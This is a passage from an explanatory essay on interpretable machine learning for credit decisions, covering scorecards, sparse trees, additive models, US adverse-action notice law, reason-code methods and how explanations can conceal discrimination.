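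In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on tabular data, including house prices and salaries. They averaged the values of similar cases, giving closer ones more weight, and compared the result with the model's output. The match was poor and got worse as the cases became less similar. It improved when they adjusted each case for its differences from the one they were explaining, as estate agents do when they value a house. Their most accurate method made these adjustments in small steps that followed the model's output. The models estimated amounts, so the results may not apply directly to yes/no decisions.

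The loan example shows why adjustment helps. The two nearest approved applicants have an average score of 660, which on its own suggests that our applicant should have been approved. Raising the first one's utilisation to 55 takes off 30 points, and lowering the second one's income to 40 takes off 40. Both then score 625. The tie no longer matters much if the applicant sees both calculations, but most of the explanation then comes from the adjustments. These equal the single-baseline Shapley values with the approved applicant as the reference.

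### Models that decide by similar cases

Suppose the lender had no formula and instead looked up the 20 past borrowers most similar to each applicant, refusing the applicant if most of them had defaulted. It would refuse our applicant because 15 of the 20 defaulted. The decision would depend only on those 20 borrowers, and removing the borrower who defaulted with an income of 60 and a utilisation of 25 would change nothing. Under the formula, removing that borrower lowers the score by more than a point.

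Both lenders could send the same letter about the 15 defaults. The letter would fully explain the decision of the lender that looks up cases, but for the lender that uses a formula, it would only be an illustration chosen after the decision. The applicant could not tell from the letter which kind of lender had sent it.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally regard nearest-neighbour models as interpretable for this reason. The choice of distance is still debatable, but it is now part of the decision rule, so an applicant who objects to it is objecting to the actual basis of the refusal. Staff can also inspect the neighbours behind wrong predictions to see whether the distance suits the task, as *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) suggests. When cases have many features, however, the neighbours may be too complicated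 to read.

Tabular foundation models fall in between. They take a set of labelled cases as part of their input and predict from them without further training, but their measure of similarity is hidden inside a large neural network. The lender can measure a case's influence by leaving it out and running the model again, but this takes one run per case. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the influence by fitting a simple linear model to the network's internal representation of the cases and applying Koh and Liang's approach to the linear model. The estimate assumes that removing one case doesn't change the representation of the others.

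A method for estimating how much each case influences a prediction was tested on 38 datasets, with up to 4,096 cases in the input. For the TabICL model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the effect of actually removing cases when they measured each case's influence on its own prediction, which is useful for finding mislabelled records. The correlation was only 0.33 when they measured a case's average influence on other predictions. A refused applicant is a new case and wants to know which past cases affected the prediction, so the lower figure is more relevant. That correlation is too weak for a lender to name particular past borrowers as the reason for a refusal.

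## Models simple enough to be read directly

A lender that decides by looking up similar borrowers can show an applicant the actual basis for a refusal. Scorecards, small decision trees and additive models allow this too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes interpretable models as ones whose form developers have restricted, either to make them useful to someone or to keep them consistent with what people know about the subject. She thinks no single definition suits every field.

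### Three ways to understand a model

A model can be readable because a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, or because each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls these properties simulatability and decomposability. A person may also be able to predict how changing a feature will affect the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people on these abilities with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and other questions about its behaviour as one variable moved through a range.

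The loan formula is readable in all three senses, but many models are readable in only one or two. An additive model with 23 features can have a clear meaning for every term, though few people could add them up in their heads. If a lender constrains a large boosted-tree model so that its score never falls as income rises, an applicant can predict that a raise won't lower their score, even without being able to calculate it. A decision tree may have hundreds of branches but need only five tests for any one person.

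Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable. A linear formula with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

### Point-based scoring systems

A scoring system gives a small whole number of points for each of a few facts, and a table converts the total into a risk. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, trace the idea to a parole score that Ernest Burgess devised in 1928. One of their own scorecards uses the Adult census data to estimate the chance that someone earns more than $50,000:

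| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | −4 |
| High school diploma only | −2 |
| Aged 22 to 29 | −2 |
| Any capital gains | +3 |
| Married | +4 |

A married 40-year-old with only a high school diploma and no capital gains scores 2, which corresponds to 35.0%. With capital gains, the score would be 5.

People used to build scorecards from expert judgement or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. Rounding can discard a lot. For example, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. RiskSLIM, by Ustun and Rudin, searches directly for the whole numbers that minimise

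(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ × (number of facts used)

Here n is the number of past cases, and y is +1 for people who had the outcome and −1 for the rest. The first term grows when scores predict the wrong outcome. λ is the increase in that term the developers would accept to remove one fact from the card. In Rudin's version, points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

RiskSLIM uses an integer programming solver, which can prove that a scorecard is the best possible but may take very long. On the FICO HELOC data, Liu and colleagues found that it reached their 15-minute limit for any scorecard with more than one feature. Their own method, FasterRisk, gives up the proof and finishes within minutes:

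1. Add features one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage, to find a good model with few features and decimal weights.
2. Swap single features in and out to find other models that fit nearly as well.
3. Multiply each model's weights by a range of constants, round them one by one in the order that does least damage, and keep the best result.

In their tests, FasterRisk produced more accurate scorecards than RiskSLIM, especially on COMPAS and HELOC, where the features are strongly correlated.

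### Optimal sparse trees

The usual way to build a decision tree is to pick the best first test, then the best test within each branch, without ever going back. Rudin complains that such trees might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Optimal methods consider the whole tree at once and minimise

share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × (number of leaves)

where a leaf is an end point of the tree. The lender's 80 past loans from the previous section show what λ does. An approved borrower who defaulted counts as an error, and so does a refused one who repaid.

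| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 1 | 40% | 0.410 | 0.430 |
| Refuse incomes of 40 | 2 | 30% | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| Refuse incomes of 40 with utilisation of 55 | 3 | 27.5% | 0.305 | 0.365 |

With λ at 0.01, the best tree makes the same decisions as the loan formula for all four kinds of applicant. With λ at 0.03, the best tree refuses everyone on the lower income, including the borrowers with low utilisation, 55% of whom repaid.

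Real datasets allow far too many trees to list, so programs such as GOSDT store the solution to each part of the problem for reuse and discard any group of trees they can prove contains no optimal tree. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than trees built one test at a time. They add that single trees of either kind rarely match random forests or boosted trees on complex tasks.

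### Additive models and how to read one decision

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

Score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Here b is a constant and f₁ is the curve for the first feature. The loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To predict a yes/no outcome, the model usually converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

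An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from many small decision trees. It goes through the features in turn. For each feature, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only that feature, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. After many rounds, each feature has a curve that anyone can plot. The method can also include terms for pairs of features.

To read one decision, we find the person's value on each curve and add up the heights. If we shift the loan formula's curves so that each averages zero, it becomes

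Score = 660 + 2 × (income − 50) − (utilisation − 40)

and our applicant's score is 660 − 20 − 15 = 625. The −20 and −15 are the interventional Shapley values, so for a model without pair terms nobody needs a separate method to obtain them.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against explaining complex models has four steps:

1. A separate explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, nobody would need the original.
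2. When the data are tables of meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.
3. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed or needlessly complicated model costs more than the extra work of building a simple one.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Afroogh and colleagues begin their argument with the same point. It is right about explanations that imitate a whole model, but many explanations are narrower. For example, "An income of $52,500 would have been enough" is exactly true of the loan model, although it describes only one change. A more defensible premise is that an explanation of a complex model must be either approximate or incomplete.

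A simple model that accurately imitates another model's outputs can still mislead people about how that model works. Rudin describes how ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. She argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are both correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

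Rudin supports the third step by pointing to clerical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a scorecard with five entries. But each percentage point of accuracy lost by using a simple model adds 1,000 wrong decisions per 100,000 applicants. The third step is therefore convincing only where the second step, an empirical claim, holds.

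### The HELOC challenge

In 2018 FICO released the HELOC data and challenged researchers to produce an explainable model of default. According to Rudin, entrants were supposed to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Chen, Lin and colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which they described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They remarked that they might be serving FICO's customers more than FICO. Their entry won the FICO Recognition Award.

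The model sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency. It calculates a probability of default for each group, then takes a weighted sum of the ten to get the final probability. It divides each numerical feature into bands and can force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the full comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

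| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, banded features | AUC, banded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | – | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 70.2% | 71.2% | 0.771 |
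| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

With banded features, the additive model scored only 0.6 points higher than XGBoost, while accuracy typically varied by about two points between test samples. So the simple model matched the complex ones here but didn't clearly beat them.

The developers of the additive model ran this comparison themselves. XGBoost gained 2.3 points from the bands, which is odd because boosted trees choose their own cut-points. Its settings may not have suited the original features. The dataset also favours simple models. FICO had already chosen meaningful features, and no model got more than 74% right in a sample where about half the borrowers defaulted. If the features contain little further information about who will default, a complex model has little to gain.

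### Evidence from other datasets

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. The result is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin says that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The formula for FICO's credit scores is also proprietary, although Lipton notes that FICO trained them with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason.

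Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a suitable formula, did best at predicting amounts. For yes/no outcomes, such as loan default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would do best on it, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for small models took much longer to train.

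Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own benchmark can't test for this trade-off because it compares interpretable models only with each other, leaving out boosted trees and tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. The HELOC comparison is older than TabPFN, so neither it nor the benchmark shows how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a scorecard over one of these newer models.

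Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal is easier to defend while the evidence is incomplete, because it would show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model in each case.

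### Why accurate simple models probably exist

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. With limited data, there is rarely a single best model, and if a large and varied set of models predicts almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. The set is probably large when very different algorithms reach similar accuracy, as most did on HELOC.

This is a conjecture about what is likely. A large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Even if it contains a simple one, that model may be very hard to find, as RiskSLIM's time-outs show.

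Model multiplicity affects simple models too. FasterRisk used the same medical data to produce two scorecards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new cases. For a 50-year-old patient whose lesion is oval with a well-defined margin, the first card subtracts two points for the oval shape and gives a risk of 6.0%. The second has no entry for oval shapes, adds a point for her age and gives 9.7%. Liu and colleagues see this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the card that best fits their knowledge, but that choice also determines which reasons the patient is given.

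### The pneumonia model

By reading a model, people can find faults that its accuracy figures don't show. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

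Testing on held-out records from the same hospitals would not expose this fault, because they contain the same pattern. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, and a doctor who sees that term lowering the predicted risk will suspect a mistake. The term doesn't show why the pattern arose, so finding the cause requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

The same thing could happen to a lender. If its staff phoned every borrower who missed a payment and arranged an easier schedule, missed payments might look harmless in its records. A model trained on those records would be dangerous if the lender stopped making the calls.

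### Obscure features and correlated terms

Decomposability requires features that people understand. For one high-risk applicant in the HELOC data, the additive model's list of main factors begins with "MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M is 6 or less", which is meaningless without the codebook. Another feature, the external risk estimate, is itself a score that combines several risk markers. A value below 64 adds 1.799 points in its group, the most for any recorded value, and the applicant can see this arithmetic but not how the estimate was calculated.

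Weights can also mislead readers. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. One of the four loan formulas that fit the lender's data equally well gives neighbourhood income a weight of −5, so a reader would conclude that the lender penalises people from richer areas.

Restrictions on the model help only partly. A rule that the score must never fall as neighbourhood income rises would exclude that formula. A penalty on the number of features would exclude any formula that uses both kinds of income. Both restrictions would still leave a choice between a formula based on personal income and one based on neighbourhood income.

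### Whether simplification harms disadvantaged groups

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) challenge the common view that simpler models are fairer. They define a simple model as one that sorts people into cells, each defined by the values of only some features, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Short decision trees do this, as do models that drop a feature. They assume that group membership does not affect the scores of people with the same features, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that lead to high scores.

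Suppose 200 applicants all earn $40,000, and half belong to a disadvantaged group. In the advantaged group, 75 applicants have a utilisation of 25 and 25 have a utilisation of 55. In the disadvantaged group, 25 have a utilisation of 25 and 75 have a utilisation of 55. The lender has money for 100 loans and draws lots when applicants tie.

| How the lender ranks applicants | Average true score of those approved | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
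|---|---|---|
| Ignores utilisation | 640 | 50 |
| Puts disadvantaged applicants with low utilisation first, then draws lots | 642 | 57 |
| Ignores utilisation but prefers the advantaged group | 647.5 | 0 |
| Uses utilisation for everyone | 655 | 25 |

The second row does better than the first on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both measures whatever share of applicants the lender approves, and better on both for some shares. The third row illustrates their other result, that a lender that ignores utilisation can raise its average by favouring the advantaged group, an incentive it would not have if it used utilisation.

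But the last row shows that the lender's full formula, the most accurate rule, halves the disadvantaged group's loans compared with a rule that ignores utilisation. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but a lender's complex model may not be that rule. The better rule in the second row also treats the two groups differently, which discrimination law may not allow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress that their results depend on their definition of simplicity. An additive model that keeps every feature need not put different people in the same cell, so the results may not apply to it.

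### A readable formula and the choice of a reason

Anyone can check the loan formula, but reading it does not settle which reason the lender should give our applicant. The formula subtracts points only for utilisation, but compared with the average applicant, ours loses more points for income than for utilisation.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also had to choose a rule for this. Theirs lists the two largest factors from each of the two groups of features that add most to the predicted risk. For the high-risk applicant above, the third and fourth factors were two bands of the same feature, an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less. A different rule could have listed another factor fourth without changing the model or its prediction.

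## Stating the reasons for a credit denial

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. Even a lender with a perfectly readable formula must therefore decide which parts of it to mention in a refusal letter. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. It also covers some refusals to increase existing credit and some changes that make its terms worse. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind the duty: to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct mistakes in their records.

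### What the notice must contain

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can give its reasons then or explain how to obtain them. The Federal Register text on Justia (2024) mentions this option and cites section 1691(d)(2) of title 15 of the US Code as the source of the duty.

The stated reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the regulation, as quoted on the banking forum BankersOnline, it isn't enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. So our lender can't just write that the applicant's score of 625 is below 650.

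The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds these rules:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If the lender used a scoring system, it may state only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason.
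- The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

A notice that read "income; proportion of credit limit in use" would therefore probably satisfy the law in our applicant's case. It would not have to mention the 20 and 15 points, or that an income of $52,500 would have been enough.

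For notices, the rule about scored factors also helps settle the dispute over how to fill in missing features. A lender that took its reasons from the conditional Shapley values could state neighbourhood income, which its formula doesn't score. Using the interventional values avoids this mistake.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If a recent bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages.

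The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used in the decision and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, and under the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA.

### The legal position in late 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample forms for notices. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both in May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

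The CFPB gave three reasons for the withdrawal. First, it now wanted guidance only where the guidance was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. Second, it was cutting back its enforcement. Third, it did not think reliance on the old guidance was a reason to keep it. The CFPB also said that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, but did not say this about either circular specifically. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

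Circulars interpret the law, so withdrawing them left the statute and Regulation B unchanged. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the regulation's appendix still bars a lender that used none of the factors listed on a sample form from ticking the closest one. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

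The regulation itself changed in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deals with three subjects:

- It states that the ECOA does not authorise claims of disparate impact, which challenge neutral policies that fall more heavily on a protected group.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricts special credit programmes for particular groups.

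The rule took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Adverse action notices are not among its three subjects, and the CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions the rule and still lists these notices among the topics covered. Shanklin and colleagues likewise conclude that the duty to notify and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic both remain in place.

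A lender that states false reasons is breaking the same law as before, but the CFPB is probably less likely to pursue it. The CFPB announced in 2025 that it would limit enforcement to what statutes require, and would not prioritise cases against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. It noted that other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers. Borrowers can still go to court, where the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) thinks many of the withdrawn documents remain useful.

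### Reason codes from a scorecard

Lenders worked out how to choose the reasons for a denial long before they used machine learning. A lender attaches a standard phrase, called a reason code, to each factor on its scorecard. It then needs a rule to decide which factors lowered the applicant's score the most.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe where the points usually come from. The developers divide each factor into categories and calculate a weight of evidence for each category:

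Weight of evidence = log( share of defaulters in the category / share of non-defaulters in the category )

They then fit a logistic regression and multiply each weight of evidence by the coefficient for its factor. Of the lender's 80 past borrowers, 32 defaulted and 48 repaid. Among the defaulters, 75% had a recorded income of 40, compared with 33% of those who repaid, so its weight is log(0.75 / 0.333) = 0.81. For a utilisation of 55, the shares are 69% and 37.5%, and the weight is 0.61. Both categories are more common among defaulters, so both would count against our applicant.

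The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons but does not require either. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

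For our applicant, the first method again gives −20 for income and −15 for utilisation, so income is the main reason. The second method compares the applicant with those who score 655, which gives 0 for income and −30 for utilisation, so utilisation is the only reason.

A lender could therefore send either of two lawful notices about the same refusal, one that lists income as a reason and one that doesn't. The ban on leaving out a principal reason doesn't prevent this, because whether income is a principal reason depends on the method.

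Even the second method's result depends on how the lender defines "slightly above" 650. If 665 counts, the comparison group also includes the applicants with an income of 60 and a utilisation of 55. The group's average income is then 50 and its average utilisation 40, the same as for all applicants, so income is again the main reason.

### Reason codes from a complex model

A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no points to look up, so the lender has to calculate each factor's contribution. The work has five steps:

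1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant.
2. Choose a reference applicant, or several.
3. Calculate how much each factor contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's.
4. Rank the factors and keep the largest few.
5. Translate them into the wording of the notice.

Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure of this kind, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues analyse the procedure. The model estimates the applicant's probability of default, p, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. The procedure works with the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so a higher value means a higher estimated risk of default. It calculates single-baseline Shapley values for whole factors, with an approved profile as the reference, and the lender states the factors with the largest values as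 its reasons.

Grouping features in the first step prevents some impossible records. Sudjianto and Burakov, who use the same kind of calculation, treat credit limit, balance and utilisation as one factor because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of the three would create an impossible record, so the calculation has to change all three together. A lender that instead adds up separate values for the three features, for instance from TreeSHAP, will generally get a different total.

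Grouping makes the last step harder. If revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts) contributes most, the cause could be high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The notice has to be specific, but the group's value doesn't show which of these is the cause. The label "revolving credit" may itself be too broad if bank references and other credit references need separate wording.

Shanklin and colleagues leave out several other tools for producing notices because those tools come with less detail about their procedures. They note that FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, has tested such tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, using different criteria to assess the reasons. Measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a lender that buys a tool needs to know which criteria the tool met.

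### The choice of reference applicants

Nair and colleagues let the lender choose the reference. They illustrate their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, but also discuss using the point on the decision boundary closest to the refused applicant. The loan example shows how much this choice matters.

| Reference | Income ($1,000s) | Utilisation (%) | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of utilisation |
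|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50 | 40 | 660 | −20 | −15 |
| Applicant just above the pass mark | 40 | 25 | 655 | 0 | −30 |
| Favourable 75th percentile on both features | 60 | 25 | 695 | −40 | −30 |
| Closest boundary point, straight-line distance | 48 | 46 | 650 | −16 | −9 |
| Closest boundary point, sum of changes | 52.5 | 55 | 650 | −25 | 0 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the approval standard. That is a good reason to reject the third row, which compares our applicant with someone 45 points above the pass mark, but it doesn't decide between the second row and the last. The references in those two rows are both within five points of the pass mark, yet one makes utilisation the only reason for the denial and the other makes it income.

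Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this choice in a simulation, where they knew the true formula for default. They generated 300,000 credit records, trained a boosted-tree model on some of them, and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They repeated this five times and explained 400 refusals each time. For each refusal, they compared the applicant with 50 approved applicants whose estimated risk was just below the cut-off. In one version they picked the 50 at random from that group, and in the other they picked those most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted the two into the same leaf.

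Switching from random to similar references changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for about 7%. So in this simulation, the choice of reference mattered much more than the model's errors. The records were artificial, and these shares could differ for a real lender.

For one applicant, the choice of references changed which factor contributed most. The applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their revolving credit. The random references also used 53% on average, but only about half had any late payments. Against these references, late payments contributed 1.87 in log-odds, more than the total gap of 1.76, because other factors were in the applicant's favour. Revolving credit was slightly in the applicant's favour, at −0.07. The similar references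 had all paid late at some point, but used only 27% of their credit on average. Against them, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

Comparing an applicant with similar references can therefore miss a serious weakness they share, just as income drops out of the comparison with the applicant scoring 655. Under the true formula, late payments were a stronger warning sign for the simulated applicant than revolving credit. Given the rest of the record, late payments raised the log-odds of default by 2.01 and revolving credit raised them by 1.05.

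However, that comparison measures something a notice is not meant to report. The law requires the notice to state the factors that the lender scored. Across all the refused applicants, revolving credit accounted for 0.42 of the average gap in the model's score. Once the rest of the record was known, it raised the true log-odds of default by an average of only 0.19, because late payments and credit inquiries already conveyed much of the same information. The 0.42 is therefore the relevant figure for a notice, even though it overstates how much revolving credit adds to what the lender knows about the applicant's risk.

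### Factors that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues raise another objection to ranking reasons by Shapley value. In their example, an applicant has four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
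|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect of 4 equally between two factors, so a notice with two reasons omits both and names late payments and inquiries instead. But correcting either omitted factor would remove the entire 4. If the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, correcting the utilisation figure would be enough for approval, while correcting either of the stated factors alone would not. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

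Shanklin and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, ranking factors by how much correcting each one would help, can also fail. For example, a model might add a penalty of 4 when an applicant has at least one of two problems. If an applicant has both, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so this ranking gives each factor zero, whereas Shapley values would give each 2. Neither method is right in every case, and Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule to replace them.

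In practice, the damage depends partly on how many reasons the notice lists. A notice with four reasons would include all four factors in the example, and according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help. The problem returns when a model has more factors than the notice can list. A lender could also treat a short history combined with high utilisation as a single factor, which would rank first with a value of 4. But the lender would have to know about the interaction before choosing its groups, and Nair's procedure groups factors by what can be communicated to the applicant.

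### Whether changing a stated factor would help

An applicant whose denial notice lists "income" may assume that a realistic raise would lead to approval. Cheon and colleagues proposed responsiveness scores, which can be used to test that assumption. A factor's score is the share of the changes the applicant could make to that factor alone that would reverse the decision.

Suppose our applicant could raise their income by up to $10,000 in steps of $1,000, or lower their utilisation to any whole percentage. Even the largest raise would bring their credit score to only 645, which is too low for approval, so income has a responsiveness score of zero. Of the 55 lower utilisation figures, the 31 from 0% to 30% lead to approval, so utilisation has a responsiveness score of 56%. A lender that compares the applicant with the average would list income first on the notice, although the applicant could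 not get the loan by changing it.

The result depends on what the lender assumes about the applicant. If a raise of up to $20,000 were possible, 8 of the 20 raises would be enough and income would score 40%. Responsiveness scores also measure one factor at a time, so they don't capture cases where the applicant has to correct two problems at once.

A US lender cannot use responsiveness scores to decide which reasons to leave out. An applicant cannot undo a past default, so its responsiveness score is zero, but the notice must include it if it was a principal reason for the denial. A lender could state its principal reasons as the law requires and mark the ones that the applicant could change to obtain approval.

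## Explanations that conceal discrimination

A lender that must state its reasons still has some choice over how to work them out, and one that discriminates has a motive to use that choice to hide it. Fairwashing means presenting a discriminatory model as fair by means of a misleading explanation. But an explanation can fail to reveal discrimination in three ways, and the lender is not always to blame:

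- Honest failure: the lender uses a standard method in good faith, and the method misses the problem.
- Selection: several explanations are true of the model, and the lender picks the most flattering. It might, for example, choose reference applicants that keep a suspicious feature off the notice.
- Design: the lender builds the model or the explanation so that the discrimination does not show.

An applicant can't tell these cases apart by reading the letter.

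Even exact Shapley values can hide discrimination when nobody intends to deceive. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's only input is a number that is equally often −2, −1, 1 or 2. People with −1 or 1 belong to one group, and people with −2 or 2 belong to a second. The group's Shapley value is zero for everyone, in both the interventional and the conditional version, because both groups have the same average output. If a lender approves outputs above 1.5, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first, but the attributions don't show this difference.

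Two results show that explanations can be deliberately made to hide discrimination. Slack and colleagues found in 2020 that LIME and SHAP, which query a model about artificial records, can produce innocent-looking explanations of a model that discriminates against real people. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated part of that work on the COMPAS data in *SHLIME* (2025), with nearly identical results. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues found in *Fairwashing* (2019) that a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one, can closely match an unfair model's decisions and still look fairer than that model. Neither result is evidence that any lender has hidden discrimination in these ways.

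### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for disputes even if nobody builds a deceptive system. Their argument has five steps:

1. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank and the applicant have opposing interests. The applicant may use the explanation to prove discrimination, so the bank wants one that nobody can contest.
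2. Post hoc methods leave many choices open, including the method, its settings, the reference data and the exact model.
3. No true explanation exists that could settle these choices.
4. The bank makes the choices.
5. The bank can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and such explanations can't serve the purposes for which the law requires them, such as contesting a decision.

Good evidence supports the second step. Four methods applied to the same model gave markedly different attributions for one person in the Adult data. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in the German Credit data. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression.

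The third step is too strong as it stands. Nothing in the loan model makes income or utilisation *the* reason for our applicant's refusal. But it is true of the model that an income of $52,500 would have been enough, whoever says so and whatever their motives. There is no right answer only about which true statement the lender should make.

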